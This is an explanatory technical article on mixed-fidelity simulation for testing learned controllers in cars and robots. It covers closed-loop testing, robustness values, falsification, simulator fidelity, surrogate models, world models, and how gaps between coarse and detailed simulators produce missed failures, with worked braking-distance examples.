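# Mixed-fidelity simulation for verifying learned controllers

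## Learned controllers, simulators and the meaning of fidelity

Mixed-fidelity simulation tests a machine's control software in several simulators that differ in speed and accuracy, often adds some physical trials, and combines all the results into one conclusion about safety. Engineers use it for cars, aircraft and robots, mostly because a crude simulator can run many tests in the time a careful one needs for a few. But the crude simulator leaves out things that may decide whether a car stops in time.

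A learned controller is a software component that chooses actions based on observations, and whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error instead of rules a programmer wrote. In a car, the observations may be camera images, laser-scanner readings or a list of nearby objects. The output may be a steering and throttle command, or a planned path that a conventional tracking program then follows. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), imitation of human or expert driving is still the main way to train such systems. Some learn from a teacher program with access to the simulator's full internal state, and others learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward.

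Nobody can read a large neural network's rule for braking from its weights. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that mathematical analysis of the weights can answer questions about small networks, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for it. Testers therefore mostly treat the controller as a black box. They choose a situation, run the controller in it, and observe what happens.

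### Why the test has to be closed-loop

The easiest way to test a driving controller is to play it a recorded drive and compare what it would do at each moment with what the human driver did. This is an open-loop test because the controller's output doesn't affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions change what it observes next. If it steers slightly left, the next camera image comes from slightly further left.

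That feedback matters because errors can grow. A controller that imitates people is trained mostly on images of the road from places where a competent driver would be. Once it drifts away from those places, its inputs look less like its training data, and it makes bigger mistakes, which carry it further off. *LaWanle* (2026), a paper on driving models that fail at simple turns, describes this compounding as a general weakness of controllers cloned from human driving. Errors cannot compound this way in an open-loop test. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists interaction with other road users and recovery from mistakes as two more things that open-loop tests cannot measure.

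*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the open-loop error of seven driving systems with their closed-loop driving scores in CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine. Open-loop error is the distance between the planned path and the human's path. The driving score multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by a penalty for each infraction, for example 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. The rank correlation between error and score was −0.36, where a perfect predictor would give −1, but with only seven systems that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest error and the second-worst driving score. The paper also cites an earlier result in which a small network matched the best open-loop scores on a standard set of recorded drives using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

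Newer open-loop scores, which check a planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress, predict closed-loop driving better. Across eight systems, one such score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving, where 1 is perfect. The sample is small, though, and some rankings still changed. SafeDrive had the best collision and road-keeping results of the eight, but it ranked third in open loop and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, since slow driving loses points in the simulator. The scoring protocol they used for these eight systems handles speed separately, so caution may not fully explain the drop.

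Learned controllers have also looked weak in closed-loop tests of dangerous moments. *LaWanle* cites a benchmark with 28 kinds of safety-critical event, in which the best of 20 learned controllers succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a planner with hand-written rules.

### Why driving or flying more is not enough

Real driving is closed-loop by nature, and it comes with no simulator to distrust. The trouble is that serious failures are rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. The American rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let R be the probability of getting through one mile without a fatal failure. Then n miles without any such failure establish R with confidence

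C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With R = 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles, assuming nobody dies. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years for the same hundred cars.

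The human rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.4, the formula still requires 214 million miles. By the same formula, a drone operator needs about three million flight hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the drone fails less than once in a million flight hours.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has now covered this sort of distance, having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is enough to compare rates of serious crashes. Its cars had 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. But Waymo says its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone. The total also pools miles from many software releases, so there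 is less evidence about any single version of the controller than the total suggests.

A new release can require new evidence, and collecting it on the road exposes other people to the failures that testers are looking for. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons why developers turn to simulation, where dangerous situations are repeatable, cheap and harmless.

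### Scenarios, safety properties and robustness values

A simulated test begins with a scenario, which is one setting of the test's parameters, such as starting speeds, positions and weather. One example of a learned controller is an emergency-braking network that receives camera images and brakes as hard as it can when a pedestrian is in the way. If the pedestrian stands still, a scenario consists of the car's speed v and its distance d from the pedestrian at the moment the pedestrian comes into view.

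The tester also needs a safety property, a precise condition that every run must satisfy. For the braking controller, it could be that the gap between car and pedestrian stays above zero at every moment. The robustness value measures by how much a run satisfies the property, and a negative value means a violation. It distinguishes a car that stops 5 cm short of the pedestrian from one that stops 5 m short, whereas a yes-or-no answer would record both simply as passes.

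Imagine a simple simulator in which the car brakes at once, at a constant 8 m/s². A car that slows at a constant rate a travels v²/2a before it stops, so here it needs v²/16 metres. The gap is smallest when the car has come to rest, and the robustness value is therefore d − v²/16. With a pedestrian 9 m ahead and a speed of 10 m/s, it is 9 − 6.25 = +2.75 m. (To make negative values meaningful, let the simulated car roll on through the pedestrian's position, and count the overshoot as a negative gap.)

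Most real properties have several parts. Testers often write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time, and the robustness value then follows from a few rules:

- For "A and B", take the minimum of the two values. Both parts must hold, so the weaker one decides.
- For "A or B", take the maximum. One part is enough, so the stronger one decides.
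- For "not A", flip the sign.
- For "always A", take the minimum over time, and for "eventually A", the maximum.

*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives these rules in full. The time rules largely follow from the rules for "and" and "or", since *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) treats "always" as a chain of "and" over time and "eventually" as a chain of "or". The braking property is an "always", so its value was the smallest gap in the run.

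An aviation example from Corso and colleagues uses several rules together. At every moment, two aircraft must be at least 500 feet apart horizontally or at least 100 feet apart vertically. The robustness value is the minimum over time of the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100). Suppose that at the worst moment the aircraft are 400 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically. The two terms are −100 and +30, so the property holds with 30 feet to spare. If the vertical distance were only 80 feet, the terms would be −100 and −20, and the run would violate the property by 20 feet.

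The number depends on how the variables are scaled. The formula counts a foot of height the same as a foot of horizontal distance, though few pilots would. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large magnitudes can dominate the result, and that the minimum and maximum operations can make the value hard for a search algorithm to work with, because they create kinks where a different part of the property starts to determine the value.

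### Finding failures, counting them and ruling them out

A tester may want to establish different things about a given property, and evidence for one is not sufficient for another.

Falsification is the search for a counterexample, a scenario in which the controller violates the safety property. In the simple braking simulator, braking from 10 m/s with a pedestrian closer than 6.25 m is a counterexample, so the search ends at once. One counterexample shows that the controller can fail, at least in that simulator. A search that finds none is much weaker evidence of safety, because the controller may fail in scenarios that weren't tried. Corso and colleagues also describe a variant in which the tester looks for the most likely failure rather than any failure, which helps to keep the search away from absurd situations.

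Estimating the probability of failure also requires an assumption about traffic, namely how often each scenario occurs. Suppose cars always meet pedestrians at 10 m/s, with distances spread evenly between 5 and 25 m. In the simple simulator, the controller fails at distances below 6.25 m, which cover 1.25 m of the 20 m range, so the failure probability is 6.25%. If the distances are instead spread evenly between 10 and 25 m, the probability falls to zero, even though the controller and simulator are the same.

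Formal verification proves that no failure occurs within stated bounds. For speeds up to 10 m/s and distances of at least 7 m, the margin in the simple simulator is never below 7 − 6.25 = 0.75 m, so no counterexample exists in that range. This proof covers infinitely many scenarios, which no number of test runs can do. Proofs are hard to obtain for systems much bigger than two variables and a formula, because they must account for every possible course of events. *Algorithms for Validation*, the textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, uses the same division, with falsification and failure probability on the sampling side and reachability analysis, which computes every state a system can reach, on the formal side.

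### Fidelity to what?

All three answers for the braking controller were about a simulator. How much we can learn from them about a car depends on the simulator's fidelity, which is how accurately it reproduces chosen properties of a stated reference. Lambertenghi and colleagues define fidelity in nearly this way and distinguish it from realism, a looser term for resemblance to the real world. The reference may be the real system or a more detailed simulator that testers trust for now. Describing a simulator as "high-fidelity" is incomplete without naming the properties and the reference.

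The properties fall into four groups that can vary independently. Dynamics covers how the vehicle moves, including its tyres and brakes. Sensing covers what the cameras and other instruments deliver to the controller. The third group covers other actors, such as pedestrians and drivers, and above all whether they react to the controller's actions. Timing covers the delays between an event, a decision and a physical effect. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide the properties more finely, into six components, and point out that a test can mix real and simulated components, as when a real car drives among virtual traffic.

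One simulator can be more realistic than another in some respects and less realistic in others, so there is no single ranking from worst to best. NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, feeds controllers images from real cameras, but the surrounding traffic replays its recorded movements whatever the controller does. Bench2Drive runs in CARLA, where other road users react and errors build up over a whole route, but the camera images come from a game engine. A tester might reasonably prefer NAVSIM for checking whether a controller recognises a cyclist at dusk, and Bench2Drive for checking whether it can merge into traffic.

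Published studies often measure only part of this. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests, and only 61 reported measures from more than one of four categories: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

Mixed-fidelity methods combine a coarse simulator, which is simplified and needs less computation, with a detailed simulator, which is more accurate but needs more. Papers usually call them low-fidelity and high-fidelity, or LoFi and HiFi. The labels are relative to the pair, so a detailed simulator in one study could be the coarse one in another.

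The simple braking simulator above is a coarse one. Its detailed partner differs in timing and in dynamics. The brakes take hold only after 0.3 seconds, during which the car covers another 0.3v metres, and they then slow it at 6 m/s² instead of 8. Stopping takes 0.3v + v²/12 metres. Running the same scenarios on both gives paired runs:

| Scenario | Coarse margin, d − v²/16 | Detailed margin, d − 0.3v − v²/12 |
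|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 9 m ahead, car at 10 m/s | +2.75 m | −2.33 m |
| Pedestrian 4 m ahead, car at 5 m/s | +2.44 m | +0.42 m |

The simulation gap is the difference between what a simulator and its reference produce from the same scenario. For the faster car the gap is 5.08 m, and the car stops comfortably in the coarse simulator but collides at about 5.3 m/s in the detailed one. With the detailed simulator as the reference, the coarse test has missed a failure. The opposite mistake, reporting a failure that the reference does not confirm, is a false alarm. For the slower car the gap is 2.02 m, and the car stops in time in both simulators, but with only 42 cm to spare in the detailed one.

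The detailed simulator also contradicts the proof that 7 m is always enough at speeds up to 10 m/s, because the 9 m scenario is a counterexample. With distances spread evenly between 5 and 25 m at 10 m/s, the failure probability rises from 6.25% to about 32%.

At 10 m/s, the delay adds 3 m to the stopping distance and the weaker brakes add 2.08 m. For the pedestrian at 9 m, a simulator that models the delay correctly but not the brakes would give a margin of −0.25 m and still show the collision. A simulator that models the brakes correctly but omits the delay would give a margin of +0.67 m and miss the collision. However, the brakes' contribution grows with the square of the speed and exceeds the delay's above 14.4 m/s.

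## How coarse and detailed simulators are made

The coarse braking simulator left out the delay before the brakes take hold and assumed stronger brakes than the car has. Engineers make practical coarse simulators in much the same way. A detailed simulator computes sensor readings, the vehicle's motion and the behavior of other road users many times per simulated second. Engineers save time by dropping or approximating some of these calculations, but each simplification hides a particular kind of failure.

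### Longer time steps

A simulator advances in steps. At each step it computes new positions, produces new observations and lets the controller act, so taking fewer steps per simulated second requires less computation. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues (2026) give the example of cutting updates from 60 per second to 10, which they expect to save a lot of computation without much effect on the outcome of some scenarios.

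In the braking test, long steps delay the controller's response. If the pedestrian comes into view just after an update, a controller running at 10 updates per second detects them up to 0.1 seconds later, during which a car at 10 m/s travels up to a metre. At 60 updates per second, the car travels at most 17 cm before the next update. Long steps also make the computed motion less accurate. The simplest method uses the speed at the start of a step for the whole step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a simulated car braking from 10 m/s at 8 m/s² takes 6.76 m to stop, instead of the correct 6.25 m.

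Both errors make the test too harsh, but another makes it too lenient. The robustness value of an "always" property is the minimum over time, but this minimum is taken only over the time steps the simulator computes. The test can therefore miss the closest approach between two vehicles if it falls between steps.

Detailed simulators can run with long steps too. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) pairs coarse and detailed driving simulators, and runs the detailed one, CARLA, with a step of 0.15 seconds. A car at 10 m/s moves 1.5 m in that time, and the study's emergency-braking test counts a failure when the car is moving within 1 m of the pedestrian.

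### Simpler equations of motion

Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control*, built a model of a racing car with 35 variables, covering each wheel's suspension, tyre forces, aerodynamics and the delays in steering and engine. They then derived simpler versions that are common in the literature:

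- Linear tyres. A tyre produces sideways force when it points slightly away from its direction of travel. Here the force grows in proportion to that angle with no upper limit, so the car cannot lose its grip.
- Centre of gravity at road level. Braking and cornering no longer shift weight from some wheels to others.
- Single-track model. The left and right wheels of each axle merge into one, as on a bicycle.
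- No actuator delay. Steering and brakes do exactly what the controller asks, at once. This is the cut that hid 3 m of stopping distance in the braking example.

Sorokin and colleagues' coarse simulator for the braking test uses a bicycle model. In its simplest, kinematic form, this model has no tyre forces, and the car goes where its front wheel points. The sideways acceleration is v² tan δ / L, where v is the speed, δ is the steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. For a car with L = 2.7 m, steering 5 degrees at 20 m/s, that comes to 13 m/s². Ordinary tyres on a dry road start to slide at around 8 to 10 m/s², so a real car would run wide. A controller could therefore pass a test in this simulator by swerving around a pedestrian in a way that no ordinary car can. At 3 m/s, the same steering angle gives only 0.3 m/s², so the model is fine for parking.

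Simpler equations don't necessarily save much time, at least for one vehicle. Sagmeister and colleagues' full model takes about 150 microseconds to compute each 800-microsecond step on a laptop processor, including logging, so it runs about five times faster than real time. Missing data is a more common obstacle to detailed models. The team didn't have the parameters of their own car's tyres, so they started with values for a road tyre and adjusted them until the simulated car behaved like the recorded one. They also added two comparison models that keep the full equations but have 10% less tyre grip or 10% less downforce, to judge whether simplified equations matter more than slightly wrong parameter values.

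### Leaving out perception

Producing camera images or laser scans and running a neural network on them takes much more computation than simulating the motion of a few cars. Many coarse simulators skip both steps and give the planning software the true positions of all objects. In the study by Sorokin and colleagues, the driving software Autoware Mini must find a pedestrian in simulated laser scans when it runs in CARLA, but receives the pedestrian's exact position in the coarse simulator.

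A simulator that replaces perception with a list of objects can't reproduce any failure that begins with a missed, late or misplaced detection. If perception is the only learned part of the car, the test no longer covers any learned component. The replacement isn't possible for a controller that turns images directly into steering commands, because no step in that controller takes a list of objects as input.

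A compromise is a statistical error model. Testers record how often the perception network misses objects and how far off its positions are, and the simulator adds random errors with the same statistics to the true positions. This takes little more computation than perfect perception. Real errors are harder to model because they come in runs. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, at 10 images per second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing any five images in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But a network that misses somebody in dark clothes at dusk will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later. If a miss follows a miss 90% of the time, the chance of five in a row is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6%, even though the overall miss rate is 10% in both cases.

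Five missed images add a half-second delay, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 5 m. This reduces the coarse simulator's margin for the pedestrian at 9 m from +2.75 m to −2.25 m. Two error models with the same average accuracy for the network can therefore predict pedestrian collision rates that differ by a factor of several thousand. An error model also describes only one version of the network, so testers have to refit it after the network is retrained.

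### Scripted traffic

Simulating other road users takes the least computation when their movements are fixed in advance. They can follow a written script or repeat what they did in a recording. Either way, they don't react properly to the car under test.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how replayed traffic affects test results. They ran four learned driving systems through the same scenes twice, once with surrounding cars that replayed their recorded movements and once with cars that followed their recorded paths but braked when something blocked the way. Across 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 to 9 when the traffic could react. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, typically because the tested car slowed down where the human driver in the recording had not, and the replayed car behind drove into it. Collisions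 that were the tested car's fault went from 113 to 139, which was not a statistically significant change. Replay therefore caused many false alarms, but it is much less clear that it hid real failures. Nobody has checked whether the reactive cars brake as human drivers would.

Pedestrians raise the same problem. A common script makes a pedestrian step out when the car comes within a set distance, and in Li and colleagues' tests this happened even when the car was on a parallel road. In their replacement, a pedestrian at the kerb steps out during a short time Δt with probability 1 − exp(−λΔt). The rate λ depends on the gap to the nearest approaching car, how long the pedestrian has waited, whether there is a crossing, and a few other factors. They fitted most of these effects to recordings of pedestrians crossing roads, but had to assume the effect of a yielding car because the recordings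 contained too few examples.

The same study gives some idea of which simplifications matter. Repeating an identical run changed the collision outcome in 5 to 6% of cases, and using a coarser road surface or a car without suspension changed no more outcomes than that. Replacing the traffic with a few simple car-following vehicles changed about half of all outcomes. That comparison altered both the number of cars and their behaviour, so the effect of behaviour alone is unclear. The roads were also mostly flat, which makes suspension matter less. Even so, a team with limited time would probably gain more from improving its traffic model than its suspension model.

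### Surrogate models and measured speeds

A surrogate model goes further than these cuts and replaces the whole simulation. It is a fast statistical approximation, fitted to earlier runs, that predicts the outcome directly from the scenario's parameters. In the braking example, it would learn a formula that predicts the margin from speed and distance without computing any motion.

Sorokin and colleagues tested a surrogate that predicts a score and an error band around it. If the whole band falls on one side of the pass/fail threshold, the tester accepts the prediction. Otherwise, the tester runs the scenario in the detailed simulator. The table gives the average time per scenario in seconds, including the time the search program needs.

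| Test | Coarse simulator | Detailed simulator | Surrogate, with detailed runs when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian | 16.3 | 30.1 | 34.8 |
| Another car cutting in | 14.7 | 28.5 | 13.8 |
| Lane change on a highway | 79.6 | 320.0 | 81.0 |

The coarse simulators are only two to four times faster, even though they replace laser scans and detailed physics with exact positions and simple geometry, because the driving software and the search program have to run either way. In an hour, a tester can run about 220 coarse braking tests or 120 detailed ones. A coarse simulator that gets many verdicts wrong isn't worth using on its own for such a small gain in speed.

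The surrogate saved no time in the braking test, presumably because its predictions were rarely certain enough to accept. In the cut-in test it evaluated 2.6 times as many scenarios as the detailed simulator, but found fewer failures that the detailed simulator confirmed (88 against 129 on average). In the other two tests it found about twice as many as the detailed simulator. A surrogate has to learn how perception, planning, vehicle and traffic behave together. It interpolates between the runs it was trained on, so it can easily miss a small region of failures between them.

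### Choosing the settings automatically

Many simulators let the user adjust fidelity through settings such as the time step, the image resolution or the number of laser points. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, because sixteen settings with only two values each give 65,536 combinations, and the best one may depend on the scenario.

SAVME, a method published by Schlichting, Boord, Corso and Kochenderfer in 2023, simultaneously learns which scenarios tend to cause failures and which fidelity settings keep the simulation both fast and accurate. It treats the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a supply of coins between trying new slot machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. SAVME maintains one probability distribution over scenario parameters and another over fidelity settings. It updates both using the simulation results,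 so that later runs concentrate on the scenarios and settings that look most promising.

Schlichting and colleagues applied a mixed-fidelity method to a car with cameras and laser scanners, using a 3D driving simulator with 16 fidelity settings and types of situation that commonly precede crashes. The method was up to 18 times faster than methods that use only the detailed simulator. They also investigated whether settings learned on some scenarios speed up the search in new ones. That depends on the settings staying accurate in the new scenarios, which is not guaranteed. For example, a laser scan that is detailed enough to detect a stopped lorry could be too sparse to detect a child.

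Baheri and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems*, treat the same problem mathematically, as two nested searches. For given settings f, the inner search looks for the scenario e with the lowest robustness value ρ:

e\*(f) = argmin over e of ρ(e; f)

The outer search looks for the settings that bring the coarse simulator's trajectories ξᴸ closest to the detailed simulator's trajectories ξᴴ:

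f\* = argmin over f of Σ ℓ(ξᴴ, ξᴸ(f))

The sum runs over a sample of tasks and scenarios, and ℓ could be the mean squared distance between the two trajectories. The main assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which means that a small change in the input changes the output by at most a proportionally small amount. Under this assumption and some further conditions, the nested search converges to an optimal solution. Changing the settings from f₁ to f₂ changes the robustness value of a scenario by at most a constant times the distance between f₁ and f₂. The paper contains no experiments.

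The assumption is doubtful for learned controllers. A slight drop in image resolution may change whether a network detects the pedestrian, which makes the margin jump. The outer search also ignores running time. If the detailed simulator's own settings are among the options, the search always chooses them because they reproduce that simulator's trajectories exactly. To get a fast simulator, a user would have to exclude the slow settings or add a penalty for running time. Baheri and Kochenderfer also intend the failures found by the inner search to guide the outer one, but those failures don't appear in the outer formula. The outer search could therefore choose settings that match the detailed simulator well in ordinary scenarios and badly in dangerous ones.

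More recent work chooses fidelity separately for each scenario. MFBO-Drive, by Osikowicz and colleagues, adjusts only the number of updates per second. It uses a statistical model to predict how badly the controller will do in any scenario at any update rate. It picks the most promising scenario at the highest rate, then runs it at the lowest rate whose predicted result is within a set tolerance of the prediction at the highest rate. In early trials, the standard approach relied too heavily on low-rate runs and settled on misleading scenarios, so MFBO-Drive forces a run at the highest rate with a fixed probability.

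In tests on more than 100,000 scenarios with a small neural-network driver, MFBO-Drive was 16.8% more efficient than a comparable search that always used the highest rate. This figure can't be compared directly with SAVME's factor of 18 because the two have different baselines. MFBO-Drive was compared with a search that was already good at choosing scenarios, it had only one setting to adjust, and its simulator, MetaDrive, was already fast.

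### Reconstructing scenes from recordings

All these simulators begin with hand-built worlds, and cars and streets from a game engine look different from real ones. Recordings from real drives avoid that problem, but a plain recording is only useful while the tested car stays on the recorded path.

Neural reconstruction turns the recording into a three-dimensional scene that a program can render from new positions. Li and colleagues' AETHER uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a huge number of small, soft-edged, partly transparent blobs, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. An optimisation program adjusts the blobs until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the recorded images. AETHER computes laser scans from the same blobs, so the scans and camera images have the same geometry. Moving vehicles and pedestrians are separate groups of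 blobs that the simulator can move.

Researchers have been building sensor simulation from real scans for several years. *LiDARsim* (2020) compared training data for a network that labels vehicles in laser scans. When trained on scans from CARLA, the network scored 0.36 on real scans, where 1 is a perfect overlap with the correct labels. It scored 0.79 when trained on scans simulated from real-world data, and 0.81 when trained on real scans. Newer reconstructions are also fast. *SimULi* (2025) renders laser scans on a single graphics card more than ten times faster than an earlier specialised method.

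Driving systems still perform worse on rendered images than on real ones. UniAD, one of the systems Li and colleagues tested, scored 0.380 for object detection on real images, 0.265 on images rendered from the recorded path, and 0.242 on images rendered 3 m to the side. The score is mean average precision, which combines how many objects a system finds with how many of its detections are correct. Most of the loss therefore occurs even when the car stays on the recorded path. Without correction, images rendered further from the path contain blur, holes and floating fragments, because the recording doesn't include those views and many arrangements of blobs fit the recording equally well. AETHER passes its images through a second neural network trained to repair such damage.

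AETHER also marks when its images are no longer good enough. For two of the four driving systems, UniAD and VAD, Li and colleagues measured how far the car can move sideways before the detection score falls below 90% of its value on the recorded path. They set the limit at 3 m for UniAD and 2 m for VAD, and used UniAD's limit for the other two systems. A step counts as trusted if the car is within its limit and its heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded one. Overall, 78% of steps were trusted, but only 64% of the collisions that were the tested car's fault happened in a trusted step (51% for VAD). So for about a third of the apparent failures, it is unclear whether the controller or the image caused the collision. This share would be larger under a stricter standard, because the 90% threshold is relative to the score on rendered images of the recorded path, and rendering already lowers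 UniAD's score there by 30%.

These tests compare images and detections with real data, but they don't compare verdicts with those from a real car. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their survey that real-world content in a simulator does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests would reach the same verdict.

### Video world models

A world model is a neural network that predicts the next images from the current ones and the controller's actions. The controller computes its next actions from the predicted images, and the network then predicts what follows, so the test runs in closed loop without explicit scene geometry or physics.

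In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared such a simulator with real hardware. They made it by training Veo 2, a text-to-video model, further on recordings of robots. Given an image of the scene and a sequence of robot poses, it predicts what the robot's four cameras will show. The team tested eight versions of a learned controller for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. In the basic comparison, each version attempted 80 combinations of scene and instruction both in the simulator and on a real robot. People watched the videos and scored each attempt as a success or a failure. Including further tests in altered scenes, the study included more than 1,600 real trials.

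The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates rose and fell with the real ones, but its predicted rates were consistently too low. The team could use it to decide which version to develop further, but would have to correct its predictions with real trials before deciding whether a version is ready for use.

The rankings also remained accurate when the researchers changed the scene. They used an image-editing model to add a coloured cloth, soft toys or an unfamiliar object to the first image, ran the simulator from the edited image, and set up the same scenes on a real table. For the best controller, the simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would lower the success rate least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most. The linear correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. Comparing controllers on unfamiliar objects was harder,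 since all of them did badly.

Choromanski and colleagues also searched for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a human hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors on the keyboard. The real robot made the same mistakes when the researchers recreated the scenes with props. This shows that a world model can find real failures without endangering anyone. However, the study gives only examples and doesn't report how many predicted failures were false alarms or how many real ones the simulator missed.

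The runs lasted only eight seconds, and keeping the four camera views consistent for a minute or more was still unsolved. Newer models are interactive in real time. In October 2026, Google DeepMind announced *Genie 4*, which generates worlds from text and image prompts for users to explore. Gangwar (2026) describes it in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life* as a research preview for selected testers. Images that stay convincing for longer would remove one obstacle to using such models for safety tests, but the verdicts would still need to be compared with results on hardware.

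### Why dangerous actions are the hardest to predict

A world model learns from recordings, which mostly show people and machines behaving sensibly. Training reduces the average prediction error over all recorded moments, so rare moments barely affect it. Suppose one moment in 100,000 is dangerous, and the model's error is 1 there and 0.01 everywhere else. The dangerous moments then contribute only 0.1% of the total error, so a model could get every one of them completely wrong and still have an excellent average score.

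In recordings of normal driving, a car almost always brakes when a pedestrian is in front of it, so a model trained on them sees very few examples of what happens when it doesn't. The model can learn that cars slow down when a pedestrian is ahead without learning that the brakes slow them. If a faulty controller then fails to brake, the model may show the car slowing down anyway, and the tester will miss the failure. It could instead show the pedestrian fading away, or a collision that would not have happened.

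The robot study found errors of this general kind. The Veo-based simulator had particular trouble when the robot touched small objects, and in one case a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Contact is also when a robot can break something or hurt someone. Choromanski and colleagues expect more varied recordings of contact to help. Their model had an advantage over one trained only on robot data because it had first been trained on a very large collection of general video. That may be why it could handle scissors and hands that the researchers had edited into the scene.

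Falsification makes the problem worse. A search program looks for the scenario with the lowest robustness value, whether the cause is a bad controller or an error in the simulator. It therefore tends to move away from ordinary behaviour, where the model has plenty of training recordings, and towards situations where it has few or none.

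## How differences between simulators produce wrong verdicts

A simulator can be wrong about many things without changing the verdict of a test. In the braking example, a car approaching at 10 m/s needs 5.08 m more to stop in the detailed simulator than in the coarse one. If the pedestrian is 30 m away, both simulators show a safe stop. If the pedestrian is 9 m away, the car stops in time in the coarse simulator but hits the pedestrian in the detailed one.

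### False alarms and missed failures

Suppose again that cars meet pedestrians at 10 m/s, at distances spread evenly between 5 and 25 m. With the detailed simulator as the reference, the scenarios divide as follows:

| | Collision in the detailed simulator | Safe stop in the detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in the coarse simulator | 6.25% | 0% (false alarms) |
| Safe stop in the coarse simulator | 25.4% (missed failures) | 68.3% |

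The coarse simulator gives the right verdict in about 75% of scenarios but misses 80% of the collisions. It never raises a false alarm because its car always stops sooner. False alarms come from simulators that are harsher than the reference, such as those with replayed traffic that drives into the back of the tested car.

A false alarm wastes engineering time and can lead a team to change a controller that was fine. But engineers investigate failures, so they have a good chance of finding the mistake when they rerun the scenario in a better simulator. They rarely rerun passes, so a missed failure can stay hidden until the controller is on the road.

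Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest stricter acceptance criteria where missed failures are the more serious error. Because stricter criteria cause more false alarms, they also ask researchers to report both error rates. In the braking example, a tester could require a margin of at least 5.08 m in the coarse simulator, instead of zero. This corrects every verdict at 10 m/s, but at 5 m/s it rejects pedestrian distances between 3.58 and 6.65 m, where the car stops in time. At 20 m/s it still accepts distances between 30.1 and 39.3 m, where the car hits the pedestrian.

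### A simulator can be good enough at one speed and wrong at another

No fixed margin works because the gap depends on speed. It is the difference between the two stopping distances:

(0.3v + v²/12) − v²/16 = 0.3v + v²/48

| Speed | Coarse stopping distance | Detailed stopping distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.93 m | 0.68 m |
| 5 m/s | 1.56 m | 3.58 m | 2.02 m |
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 11.33 m | 5.08 m |
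| 20 m/s | 25.00 m | 39.33 m | 14.33 m |

The coarse verdict is wrong when the pedestrian's distance lies in the band between the two stopping distances. For a car moving at 2 m/s in a car park, the band is 68 cm wide, and a tester who only cares about pedestrians more than a metre away can use the coarse simulator safely. At 20 m/s the band is over 14 m wide, though the coarse simulator is still right about a pedestrian at 60 m. Testers who look for the limits of safe operation work close to the band, so they should expect more wrong verdicts than a sample of ordinary driving would suggest.

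Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated vehicles, said that a simulator may be adequate for planning or control but unsuitable for perception, sensor effects or hardware timing.

### How a small error grows

The braking gap follows from a formula because the car only has to stop. When a controller steers continuously, a difference between simulators goes around the loop again and again:

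1. One simulator draws a lane marking a few pixels further left than the other.
2. The controller steers slightly further left.
3. At the next update the car is a centimetre further left, so the new image differs because of the drawing and also because of the car's position.
4. The controller responds to both differences, and the cycle repeats.

A simple model shows what can happen. Let eₖ be the sideways distance between the cars in the two simulators after k updates. Each update adds a fresh error b and multiplies the existing distance by a factor g, which depends on how the controller reacts to being off course:

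eₖ₊₁ = g·eₖ + b

When the error per update is b = 1 cm and there are 10 updates per second, a controller with g = 0.9 steers back towards its course, and the cars are 9.6 cm apart after three seconds and never more than 10 cm apart. With the same error per update but g = 1.1, they are 1.64 m apart after three seconds, which is enough to put one of them in the next lane.

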